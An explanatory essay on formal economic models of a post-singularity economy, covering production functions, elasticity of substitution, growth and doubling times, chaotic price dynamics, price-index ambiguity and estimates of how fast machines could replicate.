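# Formal Models of Economies After a Technological Singularity

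## What a post-singularity economy is, and the economics needed to discuss it

A post-singularity economy is a system of production, exchange and ownership in which machines exceed humans at essentially all mental work. The singularity is the jump in machine intelligence that would make this possible. Nobody has observed such an economy, so claims about it rest on reasoning from assumptions. Economists do much of that reasoning with growth models, the small sets of equations they use to explain why industrial countries became rich. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had written similar equations for machine intelligence by 1985, but few mainstream economists took up the subject until much later. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek collect sixteen studies on what happens to an economy when machines think as well as people, or better.

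Suppose a program can do everything an accountant does, and each additional copy costs no more than the computer it runs on. Suppose the same is true for engineers, managers and scientists. Would total output rise by a tenth or a thousandfold? What could the human accountant still earn, and who would get the income that used to be paid as wages? How could anyone answer these questions without being able to run the experiment?

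The economist Robin Hanson described a post-singularity economy in plain words in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He imagined brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains that can do those people's work. The first might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands. Skilled labour would stop being scarce, growth would speed up enormously, and most income would go to people who own land or the businesses that build and run the machines. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches similar conclusions with a formal model. It assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation grows without bound. Output then grows at least as fast as computation, no wage stays above the cost of the computation that would replace the worker,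 and wages shrink towards zero as a share of total income.

Hanson may well be right, but a reader who doubts him has trouble saying where he goes wrong. Restrepo's assumptions are easier to identify and dispute. For example, he assumes that enough computation can make up for the lack of a human touch in work such as therapy. A reader who thinks it never can is able to set the amount of computation therapy requires to infinity and solve the model again.

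### Three meanings of one word

Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in use and noted that many writers mix several of them. He sorted the main ones into three groups. The first is accelerating change, in which technology, and the economy with it, grows exponentially or faster. The second is the prediction horizon, the idea that people with today's knowledge cannot foresee what comes after superhuman intelligence. The third is the intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better one.

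These ideas need not all hold at once. Machine intelligence might improve at a steady pace and still pass through the whole human range in a few years, because that range is narrow. Sandberg called this a linear takeover, and he read Hanson's early model of machine workers as an economic version of it.

Economic models cover the three groups unevenly. Most formalise accelerating change. Curves fitted to thousands of years of economic history, models in which firms can copy workers, and models of task-by-task automation all belong to this group, because each produces a path for output and usually for wages. Economics has hardly any formal treatment of the prediction horizon. Sandberg found one case, Hamacher's model of price-setting, in which small uncertainties about today's market can grow exponentially until nobody can forecast the price.

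Formal models capture the intelligence explosion poorly. Models in which machines do the research that improves machines come closest, but Sandberg remarked in 2010 on how few models showed such an explosion happening, and that gap remains. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that recent models mostly track how efficiently AI uses computing power. In these models, the amount of roughly human-level research labour that a given stock of chips can supply grows explosively. The equations can therefore describe the equivalent of a billion competent researchers, which would change the world, but not a single mind that far surpasses any human.

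### Output, wages and who gets the income

A production function is an equation that gives output from inputs. In its simplest form, the inputs are capital, K (machines, buildings, computers), and labour, L. Economists usually assume that doubling every input doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, justify this by imagining a second Earth with the same workers and machines, which would presumably produce as much as the first.

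The most common version is the Cobb–Douglas function, for example Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). With one unit each of capital and labour, output is one unit. If capital then grows eightfold and labour stays the same, output only doubles, because each additional machine has fewer workers to go with it and adds less than the one before.

An input's marginal product is the extra output from adding one more unit of it, and in a competitive market wages equal the marginal product of labour. If a bakery with ten workers makes 100 loaves an hour and an eleventh worker raises that to 106, the marginal product of labour is six loaves. The hourly wage is also worth six loaves, because a bakery that pays less loses its staff to a rival and one that pays more loses money on the last person it hires. The eleven workers together earn 66 of the 106 loaves. The labour share, the fraction of total income that goes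 to humans as wages, is therefore about 62 percent, close to the 60 percent that *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives for today. Most models of a post-singularity economy assume that everyone has a job, so when one of them yields a very low wage, Trammell and Korinek advise reading it as widespread unemployment.

In a Cobb–Douglas production function, the exponent on labour is the labour share, and no change in technology can move it, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains. This suited the twentieth century, when the labour share in rich countries stayed roughly constant. It is a poor fit for studying a post-singularity economy, because an economist who combines machines and human workers in a Cobb–Douglas function assumes from the start that the workers keep their share.

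The constant-elasticity form, or CES, leaves the matter open. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If ε is 0.5 and machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms raise the ratio of machines to labour by only 0.5 percent. With equal weights on the two inputs the function is

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

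Cobb–Douglas is the special case ε = 1. With one unit of capital and one of labour, every version gives an output of 1, a wage of 0.5 and a labour share of 50 percent. The versions part company when capital grows a hundredfold and the number of workers stays put:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 10 | 5 | 50% |
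| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

In the top row labour is a bottleneck: it stays scarce and holds output below 2 however many machines the economy piles up, and the workers collect nearly everything. In the bottom row a machine can do anything a worker can. Output rises fiftyfold, and the wage does not move at all. The row above it is the one people tend to forget. With an elasticity of 2, wages rise more than fivefold while the labour share collapses, so "workers lose their share" and "workers get poorer" are separate claims and a model has to be asked about each. (The arithmetic also leaves out land and other natural resources. Once machines compete with people for those, wages can fall outright.)

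As far as anyone can measure, the real economy is in the top two rows of this table. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), the revised version of the same review, puts today's elasticity between capital and labour at no more than one. The dispute about advanced AI is largely over whether it would move the economy down the table. Accountants remain the scarce input if AI is a tool that makes them faster, but not if it provides machine labour, meaning work by machines that can replace them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) identifies the scarce input in three cases. While AI remains a tool, human thinking limits output. If AI can do some essential tasks alone, the limit is human thinking on the remaining tasks, and people move into those and earn well. If AI can stand in for human thinking generally, the limit becomes physical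 capital such as computers and robots.

### Where growth comes from

An economy accumulates capital when it saves more than it loses to wear. Suppose it has 300 units of capital, produces 100 units a year, and each year saves 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear. In the first year it saves 20 units and loses 15, so it ends with 305. With the Cobb–Douglas function above and a fixed workforce, wear rises in proportion to capital, but output, and therefore saving, rises more slowly. Growth stops at about 462 units of capital, with output only about 15 percent higher than at the start.

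Saving alone therefore cannot explain two centuries of rising incomes. The standard explanation is technology that makes each hour of labour more productive, which has improved by about 2 percent a year in the leading economies. But if new machines also supply the labour needed to use them, each unit of capital adds as much output as the one before. In the example, 300 units of capital would keep producing a third of their number every year, and the economy would grow at 1.7 percent a year forever without new technology.

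That figure is modest. Full automation, the state in which machines can do every task in production at a finite cost, removes a constraint on growth. How fast the economy then grows depends on how fast machines can build more machines, and Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth because they think that rate would be high.

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate, so a quantity growing at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum put the doubling time of the world economy in 2008 at roughly 15 years, which corresponds to growth of 4.6 percent a year.

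Models differ in how they treat the 2 percent. An exogenous growth model assumes that technology improves at that rate, however much research is done. In an endogenous model, the rate depends on inputs such as the number of researchers. In the simplest kind, twice as many researchers turn 2 percent into 4. Semi-endogenous models add that new ideas become harder to find, so a constant number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. AI that does research can therefore affect the pace of invention in endogenous and semi-endogenous models, but not in exogenous ones.

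All the growth discussed so far has been exponential, with a constant percentage rate and therefore a constant doubling time. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double their numbers in the first year, triple them in the second, and so on. One robot becomes 2, then 6, then 24. After ten years there are almost 40 million, whereas doubling every year would have produced 1,024. The number of robots is still finite on every date.

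A quantity can also grow to infinity in a finite time. Suppose it doubles in one year, doubles again in the next six months, then again in three months, with each interval half as long as the last. The intervals add up to two years, so the quantity is infinite after two years. This is called a finite-time singularity, and it has little in common with the futurists' singularity besides the name. Sandberg found few if any people who believed in literally infinite progress, though some critics had dismissed the whole subject because they assumed its proponents did. Ord warns modelers that one popular equation can produce faster-than-exponential growth only by going to infinity in a finite time. Other equations that are just as easy to write grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date.

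No economy can produce an infinite amount, so an equation of this kind must stop describing the world at some point before its critical date. It may still describe earlier years better than an exponential does. Ord thinks a model can be good within a limited range, which seems right, provided its author has some idea where that range ends.

### Scenario, model and forecast

A scenario describes a course of events, with or without stating the assumptions behind it. A formal model consists of stated variables, equations and parameter values, from which anyone can derive and check the conclusions. A forecast also includes a claim that its assumptions are true, or the odds that they are. "Post-AGI" (after artificial general intelligence, machines able to do most valuable mental work) usually names a scenario. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, uses the term for a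 class of scenarios and attaches no date to it.

Economists can use a model to work out what would happen to wages if machines replaced all human labour. People often argue about such a model as if it were a forecast that machines will do so. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, did make that forecast in 1960, and predicted it would happen soon. It didn't, which counts against his forecast but has no bearing on what would happen to wages if it did.

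Korinek and colleagues separate model, scenario and forecast unusually well. They built one model of the American economy up to 2030 and ran it with three sets of inputs, such as how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much they gain per task. GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than without AI under the modest inputs, 8.3 percent higher under the middle ones and 32 percent higher under the extreme ones, where the labour share also falls from 60 to 45 percent. They attach no probabilities to these outcomes and write that "The scenarios are not predictions". They then asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and fed the median answers into the model, which produced a result close to the middle scenario. That result is closer to a forecast, but it is based on the public's beliefs.

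A model's omissions limit the results it can produce, even when the model is honest. In this one, faster research adds very little to growth, even under the extreme inputs. According to the paper, the model cannot produce explosive growth with any inputs, because physical tasks still hold research back in its equations and it omits some of the feedback between research and automation. The paper describes its figure for the effect of research as probably a lower bound.

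## Why an economy after a jump in intelligence is hard to imagine

The best-known reason to doubt that anyone can model a post-singularity economy comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He called this "a point where our old models must be discarded". When he asked himself what would happen a month or two later, he could offer only an analogy to the rise of humankind among the animals.

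Vinge reported that science-fiction writers ran into the problem first. When they tried to write specific stories about future technology, more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge had the same difficulty. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell sent him a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

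In that account Vinge wrote that extrapolation breaks down at the singularity and that "new models must be applied". This leaves economists more room than his 1993 wording, since they can replace the old models with new ones. Vinge also thought the world would pass beyond human understanding, so he can't have expected much of the new models. He still predicted true technological unemployment on the way to the singularity and, beyond it, minds that copy and merge parts of themselves.

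### A wall or a fog

In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that Vinge had combined separate claims, some of which could be true without the others. Progress might become extremely fast, and superintelligence might appear, while people could still foresee much of what followed. Bostrom considered unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that nobody can know what comes afterwards, however hard they study it. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they could not foresee the effects of anything they did today.

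Bostrom also thought people could predict some things about the world after a singularity. If several independent agents compete, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. He suspected that there might be only one dominant agent, in which case he would look at the values of whoever built it, because a very capable agent would arrange the world to suit its goals. A person might predict much of what such an agent does without having any idea what it is like to be one.

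Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison, in which posthuman minds will be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem unable to think abstractly at all. Humans can, and they already have sciences of mind that apply to minds unlike their own. Hanson conceded that new kinds of mind might make the future even harder to foresee, but he saw no sharp point beyond which foresight becomes impossible. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that prediction doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 American election, nobody knew that Clinton would beat Dole, but it was reasonable to give a Clinton victory a very high probability.

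Sandberg complained that people would end discussion by declaring that "we cannot predict anything" about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end an argument by invoking the will of God.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, defended Vinge. He thought that people describing life after the singularity were relying on unstated assumptions from their own world. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent. These questions matter to economics because it studies how parties with different aims divide scarce things. If there were no conflict, no scarcity and only one party, a model of wages and prices would have nothing to describe.

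Scarcity looks the safest of the three. Sandberg notes in his later review that the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, even if it expands at the speed of light. Anything that takes up room therefore can't grow exponentially forever. It is much harder to say whether many agents with different aims will exist, and most economic models assume they will.

Bostrom and Hanson have the stronger general argument, because the claim that nobody can predict anything is false if people can predict even one thing.

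The obstacles that Vinge grouped together still deserve separate treatment, because each one defeats a different kind of prediction.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. A person who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. For the same reason, in an economy full of machines that are better than people at engineering and business, a human economist will not be able to predict exactly which products the machines will invent.

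The result of an intelligent agent's actions can be easier to predict than the actions themselves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that he has no idea what move Kasparov would make in a given position against a weaker grandmaster, but he still expects the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict a single turn but is confident of the destination.

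*Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess machine called RandomBlue. A spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator is equally unsure of each machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A bizarre move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the spectator has probably overlooked something. In *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Kasparov explained that the best humans no longer play machines because it's "useless because you know the outcome."

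Predictions of this kind require some knowledge of the agent. Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city. The rules of chess define the goal, but no one defines a goal for an economy, whose participants want different things.

But economists can often make predictions while knowing very little about agents' goals. Restrepo predicts that the cost of the computation needed to replace a worker sets a ceiling on wages, regardless of which firm replaces its accountants first, or how. This assumes that employers prefer to pay less and that suppliers of computation are free to undercut each other. If one company or machine controlled all the computation, it could charge far more than cost, and the ceiling would rise.

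Vinge's distinction between two kinds of superhuman intelligence helps show where this reasoning is weakest. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is different in kind, and he doubted that a sped-up dog's mind would reach even one human insight in a thousand years of living. Models that treat machines as extra workers or researchers describe the weak kind. Their agents are similar enough to people that ordinary assumptions about buying and selling may plausibly hold. For the strong kind, a modeller has to simply assume what the agents' goals are.

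### Prices that nobody can forecast

Some forecasts fail even when the participants are simple-minded and the forecaster knows the equations exactly. Hamacher's model, the one formal treatment of the prediction horizon that Sandberg found, is of this type. It is a cobweb model, a standard description of markets in which producers must decide how much to make before they know the price. Hog farmers are the usual example. This season's quantity determines the price, and the farmers then use that price to decide on next season's quantity:

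p(t+1) = D(q(t))

q(t+1) = S⁻¹(p(t+1))

Here D gives the price that buyers will pay for a quantity q, and S gives the price at which producers will supply it. A high price leads to a large herd, which leads to a low price, which in turn leads to a small herd. Depending on the shapes of the two curves, the price may settle down, repeat a cycle or fluctuate chaotically.

In the chaotic case, a small error δ₀ in the starting data grows on average at a fixed exponential rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. While the error remains small, its size after t rounds is about

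δ(t) ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt).

If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the horizon is

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because the prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, even much better measurements extend it only a little. Heninger (2023) calculated this for a pinball machine, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks on the table after 12 bounces. By the formula, measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely adds only about four more bounces. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit, as the research group AI Impacts argues in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. A post-singularity forecaster would therefore face it too.

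Chaos does not need a complicated economy. Uchiyama (2023), in *Odd period cycles and ergodic properties in price dynamics for an exchange economy*, studied two people who trade two goods. The price of the first good rises when people want more of it than there is, and falls when they want less. With the quantities and tastes that he chose for his calculations, the rule is

p(t+1) = p(t) + a × (1/p(t) − 1),

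where a is the speed at which the price adjusts. Supply equals demand at a price of 1. If a is below 2, a price that starts near 1 settles there. Between about 2.78 and 4, Uchiyama proved, the rule produces chaos.

At a speed of 3.5, starting prices of 2.000 and 2.001 become 2.08 and 2.06 after ten rounds, so a forecaster who had confused the two starting prices would hardly notice. After twenty rounds, the prices are 11.2 and 1.1.

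The average is much more predictable than the price in any one round. At this speed the price stays between about 0.24 and 11.2, so its rises and falls must nearly cancel over a long period. Adding up the rule over many rounds then shows that the average of 1/p, the amount of the first good that one unit of the second buys, approaches 1. After a thousand rounds it is within about a third of one percent of 1, whatever the starting price. Uchiyama also calculated the long-run average of the price itself at different speeds. To his surprise, it changed smoothly, apart from a few bumps, while the price went from settling down to cycling to chaos.

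Weather is also chaotic. Nobody can forecast it more than about ten days ahead, as AI Impacts notes, but historical averages still support statistical predictions. Growth models describe averages over years, so chaotic prices affect them little. Chaotic prices do rule out more specific predictions, such as the price of computing on a particular day ten years from now.

Faster trading could make the economy even harder to predict. In Uchiyama's market, faster adjustment causes the chaos, so machines that reprice everything continually might make markets more erratic than people do. They might also anticipate the swings and trade in ways that remove them, which his two consumers never try to do. The forecast horizon is also measured in rounds, so a horizon of twenty rounds shrinks from almost three weeks to twenty seconds if each round lasts a second instead of a day. In *Approaching the Singularity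 Behind the Veil of Incomputability*, Devereaux (2019) expects something similar for technology in general: as new technologies make whole sectors obsolete at shorter and shorter intervals, the period over which people can say anything about the future shrinks too.

### Relationships used outside their range

A long-run average is a good guide to the future only while the rules that produced it hold. An economy after the singularity would have different rules, and this is a more serious problem for growth models than chaos is.

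Part of the difficulty is extrapolation. In the previous section's table, raising the elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2 made an enormous difference to output when capital grew a hundredfold. If capital grows by only half, the same three functions give outputs of 1.20, 1.22 and 1.24. Given the errors in real statistics, an economist with data from only that narrow range would have great difficulty telling the functions apart, and so would have little basis for choosing one to predict output after a hundredfold increase.

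People also change their behaviour when circumstances change. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, about government policy in 1976. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment was low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms came to expect inflation, they built it into their wage demands and prices, and the relationship broke down.

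The same objection applies to a savings rate or a pattern of job changes estimated from today's households. Parents save for a child's education partly because education raises wages, and it is unclear what they would save for if it no longer did.

Unequal speeds would also disturb the relationship between technology and the people and institutions that adapt to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if everything accelerated together, history would follow the same course in less time. But humans and their institutions are hard to speed up, so they would become slower relative to technology. The paper compares this to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Any estimate of how quickly workers retrain, or how quickly courts and regulators respond to an invention, comes from a century in which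 they had far more time to adapt to each change.

Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that a change of policy doesn't affect, chiefly people's tastes and the available technology. This helps less with a singularity, which changes technology by definition and may also change tastes if machines become buyers in their own right. Even after a singularity, income has to go to someone, and nobody can spend more than they earn, own or borrow. A modeller can also keep an equation and solve it for a wide range of values, which is more honest than inserting today's estimate and reporting a single answer.

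### Stories that persuade by their detail

Some people respond to all this by giving up on equations and describing the future as concretely as they can. Their descriptions are often more convincing than they should be. In a 1983 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed why. They asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and another how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher estimate, even though the first group's question already included floods caused by California earthquakes.

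An added detail gives a scenario a cause and makes it easier to picture, but it can only lower the probability that the whole scenario is right. A scenario with ten details, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, has about an 11 percent chance of being entirely right. Hanson's account of brain emulations becomes easier to believe with each detail he adds about what the copies cost and how they live, but a careful reader should consider the whole account less likely with each addition.

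The same objection applies to formal models, since their conclusions also depend on all their assumptions holding. But those assumptions are few. Restrepo's conclusion about wages depends mainly on the two described in the previous section, and it holds whether the machines are brain emulations, language models or something else.

In *Accelerando* (2005), one of the most detailed stories of this kind, Charles Stross tries to depict an economy that humans can't follow. As Marszalski (2021) recounts in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, a set of resource-allocation algorithms called Economics 2.0 makes capitalism obsolete late in the century, while machines take the solar system apart to build computers. Ordinary people can't retrain for the new system. Some upload their minds and make copies of themselves, but the copies are still human and still can't compete. Anyone who accepts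 enough extensions to take part stops being a conscious person in any recognisable sense and becomes a "journal file of bid/request transactions between various agents".

None of the passages that Marszalski quotes explains how Economics 2.0 determines who gets what. Stross describes it from the outside, through the people it excludes. This is a sensible way for a novelist to deal with Vinge's wall, similar to predicting how a chess game will end without predicting the moves. But it gives readers no mechanism to check if they wonder whether the excluded humans would really end up poor.

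### Measuring output when prices collapse

Even with perfect foresight, it would be hard to choose units for measuring output. Suppose an economy produces 10 units of computing and 90 units of human care, all at a price of 1, so total spending is 100. Computing then grows a thousandfold to 10,000 units, and its price falls to 0.001. The quantity and price of care don't change. People still spend 10 on computing and 90 on care. How much has output grown?

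At the old prices, the new output is worth 10,000 + 90 = 10,090, against 100 before, so output has grown about 101-fold. At the new prices, the new output is worth 100 and the old output would have been worth 10 × 0.001 + 90 = 90.01, so output has grown only 1.11-fold. Economists often compromise with the Fisher index, the square root of the product of the two growth factors, which here gives growth of about 10.6-fold.

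Many statistical agencies instead compare each year only with the year before and multiply the results. If the change in computing happens in many small steps and people spend a tenth of their money on it throughout, the linked total is 1,000^0.1, or almost exactly 2.

| How prices are treated | Growth in output |
|---|---|
| Old prices throughout | 100.9-fold |
| Fisher index, start against end | 10.6-fold |
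| Small steps linked together | 2.0-fold |
| New prices throughout | 1.11-fold |

All four figures describe the same computers and care. Using the old prices values each of the 10,000 units of computing at 1, as if someone would still pay that much for it. At the new prices, even the original computing is nearly worthless, so the growth in computing hardly counts. The linked figure is the best of the four measures of how much better off people are, provided that their tastes lead them to spend a tenth of their money on computing whatever it costs.

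Because of this ambiguity, a claim about explosive growth, such as that the economy will double in a month, has no definite meaning unless it states the price basis. Hanson wrote in 2008 that after a new transition the world economy "would soon double in somewhere from a week to a month" (quoted in Econlib 2008). In the example, suppose the quantity of computing doubles every month while its price halves. At the old prices, output grows by 10 percent in the first month and by 98 percent in the tenth, so the economy is soon almost doubling every month. By the linked measure, output grows about 7 percent a month and takes ten months to double. At the latest month's prices, output never rises more than about 11 percent above its starting level.

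New products make the problem worse because they have no earlier price. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that today's economy would stupefy a Roman merchant. Antibiotics, for example, never had a price in Roman money, and no index can recover one. Most growth models avoid the problem by assuming a single kind of output, but it returns when someone compares their results with real GDP.

Some results don't depend on a comparison with old prices. The labour share is one, because it divides this year's wages by this year's income. A wage stated in particular goods is another. If an hour of care work produces one unit of care, a carer in the example can buy a thousand times as much computing with an hour's pay as before, but the same amount of care.

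## How a story about the singularity is turned into a model

In many stories about a post-singularity economy, machines do every job, including building more machines, so the economy explodes. To find out whether the explosion follows, a modeller chooses a question, lists the actors and the scarce inputs, and rewrites the story as assumptions. The modeller then decides which quantities the model will determine and which will be fed in, writes the equations, chooses a range of values for each number, and solves the model. Finally, the modeller changes one assumption at a time to see which ones matter, and states where the model stops applying. Most of the difficulty comes before the algebra, which takes three lines in this example.

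### From a sentence to a list of assumptions

The claim that output "explodes" could mean that output becomes very large, that it grows fast, or that its growth rate keeps rising. A modeler might ask how fast output grows once machines do every job. A model built to answer that question won't cover who owns the machines. To avoid the problems of measuring output with a price index, the modeler can assume there is only one good, which people can either consume or use as a machine.

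Nobody works, so only the owners' decisions matter. They consume part of the output and turn the rest into new machines. Machines are the only scarce input. Land, ore and energy are missing from the story, and omitting them from the model is also an assumption.

| Phrase in the story | Assumption in the model |
|---|---|
| "Machines do every job" | Output depends only on the number of machines |
| "including building more machines" | Any unit of output can become a new machine |
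| "so the economy explodes" | None, because this is the conclusion to test |
| (nothing) | Owners save a fixed share of output |
| (nothing) | A fixed share of machines wears out each year |

The last two rows have no counterpart in the story, but without them the model has no solution.

The modeller chooses the saving rate, the rate of wear and the output of each machine, and the model determines the number of machines and the level of output. Another modeller could choose different inputs. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, explained saving through the supply of and demand for investment capital. In his slow mode of growth, people's impatience limits the return on investment. In his fast mode, returns are so high that the world's total wealth sets the limit. A model that fixes saving at 25 percent could not produce a switch between these modes. From historical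 trends, Hanson guessed that the switch might come in about a century and a half.

### Solving the model

Let K be the number of machines, Y output per year, A the output of one machine per year, s the share of output that owners save, and δ the share of machines that wears out each year. Then

Y = A × K

change in K per year = sAK − δK

growth rate = sA − δ.

The third line is the second divided by K. Output is proportional to the number of machines, so it grows at the same rate. Trammell and Korinek read A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.33, a machine takes three years to build a copy of itself.

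| What changes | A | Saving | Wear | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.33 | 25% | 5% | 3.3% | 21 years |
| Owners save more | 0.33 | 60% | 5% | 15% | 4.6 years |
| Machines cost a tenth as much per unit of output | 3.33 | 25% | 5% | 78% | 11 months |
| Machines wear out twice as fast | 0.33 | 25% | 10% | −1.7% | (shrinks) |

In every row, machines do all the work and build more machines, as in the story, but the economy may double in less than a year, grow about as fast as the world economy does now, or shrink. The growth rate depends on replication cost and saving, which are not specified in the story. With the starting values for A and wear, owners have to save at least 15 percent of output just to replace worn-out machines.

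Each of these rows has a constant growth rate, so none of them explodes if "explodes" means that growth speeds up. For growth to be superexponential, A has to rise. If new technology raises A by 2 percent a year from the starting values, growth climbs from 3.3 percent to about 12 percent after 35 years and 28 percent after 70.

The model stops applying at some point. At a growth rate of 78 percent a year, output after a century would be about 10³⁴ times its starting level, and the machines needed to produce that much would not fit on any planet.

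### Adding land

Suppose that production also needs land, that nobody can make more of it, and that a tenth of all income goes to its owners. In Cobb–Douglas form, with the amount of land set to 1, output becomes

Y = A × K^0.9.

Returns to machines now diminish, as they did with a fixed workforce, and the growth rate of machines, sA/K^0.1 − δ, falls as K rises. Without new technology, growth fades as follows:

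| Years from the start | Output growth, A = 0.33 | Output growth, A = 3.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 70% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 38% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 12% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 6% |

With the starting values, growth eventually stops when output is about 99 times its original level. With the cheaper machines, growth also stops, but output is already about 165 times its original level after ten years. Land can therefore halt growth even if the economy first becomes enormously larger.

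New technology keeps growth going. If it raises the output from given inputs by 1 percent a year, growth settles at 10 percent a year, because some of the extra output is invested in more machines, which produce more output. Growth g is the 1 percent from technology plus 0.9 × g from additional machines, so g is 10 percent. Trammell and Korinek put today's natural-resource share below 5 percent. With a share of exactly 5 percent, growth would be 20 times the rate of technological improvement instead of 10 times. They also consider the case in which machines substitute poorly for the fixed input. Land then takes a growing share of income, and its fixed supply eventually halts growth.

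### Measuring how fast machines could copy themselves

Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) attempts to measure A with American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used tables covering 398 sectors and data on how much equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out. He then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself with today's production methods. Sandberg had described the general form of this calculation, in which an economy whose industries reinvest everything they make tends towards fixed proportions and grows exponentially.

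Binder added his assumptions cumulatively, so a reader can see what each one costs. These are his results for factories running at their current hours:

| Assumptions so far | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and owners reinvest everything | 61% | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing replace workers, at a cost | 56% | 1.2 years |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 51% | 1.4 years |
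| Equipment and buildings take time to deliver | 45% | 1.5 years |
| Owners consume part of the output | 23% | 3.0 years |

Consumption makes by far the largest difference, which agrees with the simple model. The price of robots matters less. In Binder's central case, a robot body costs $30,000. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the 56 percent in the second row falls to 33 percent.

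These rates are higher than the 28 percent that owners in the simple model would get by reinvesting everything at A = 0.33, partly because Binder's economy specialises in making capital goods. Machinery rises from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to almost 20. He expects the American economy to take several years to make this shift. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and for the best production recipes since 1947. The doubling time before consumption then falls to between four and eight months.

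His numbers assume today's production methods, which a fast-growing economy would soon outgrow. He estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large, which is only two doublings, would use up most of the world's oil. He also calculated growth with all-electric energy and factories staffed around the clock. It is 45 percent with solar power and batteries, and 79 percent with fossil fuels at today's extraction costs.

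Readers raised two further objections in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One thought that factories for advanced computer chips might not be able to double so fast. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital needed, but he conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his broader sectors. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. In the model, owners keep reinvesting whether or not anyone wants more cars. Binder expects competition between firms and between countries to push owners to do this, and he may be right, but the tables contain no evidence on whether it would.

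### Probabilities instead of a single story

A table with a few rows covers only a few possible futures. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, complained that the best-known futurists each considered only one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, had published date ranges for the development of AI without saying how likely they were. Rayhawk and colleagues built a web tool, The Uncertain Future, in which people entered probabilities instead.

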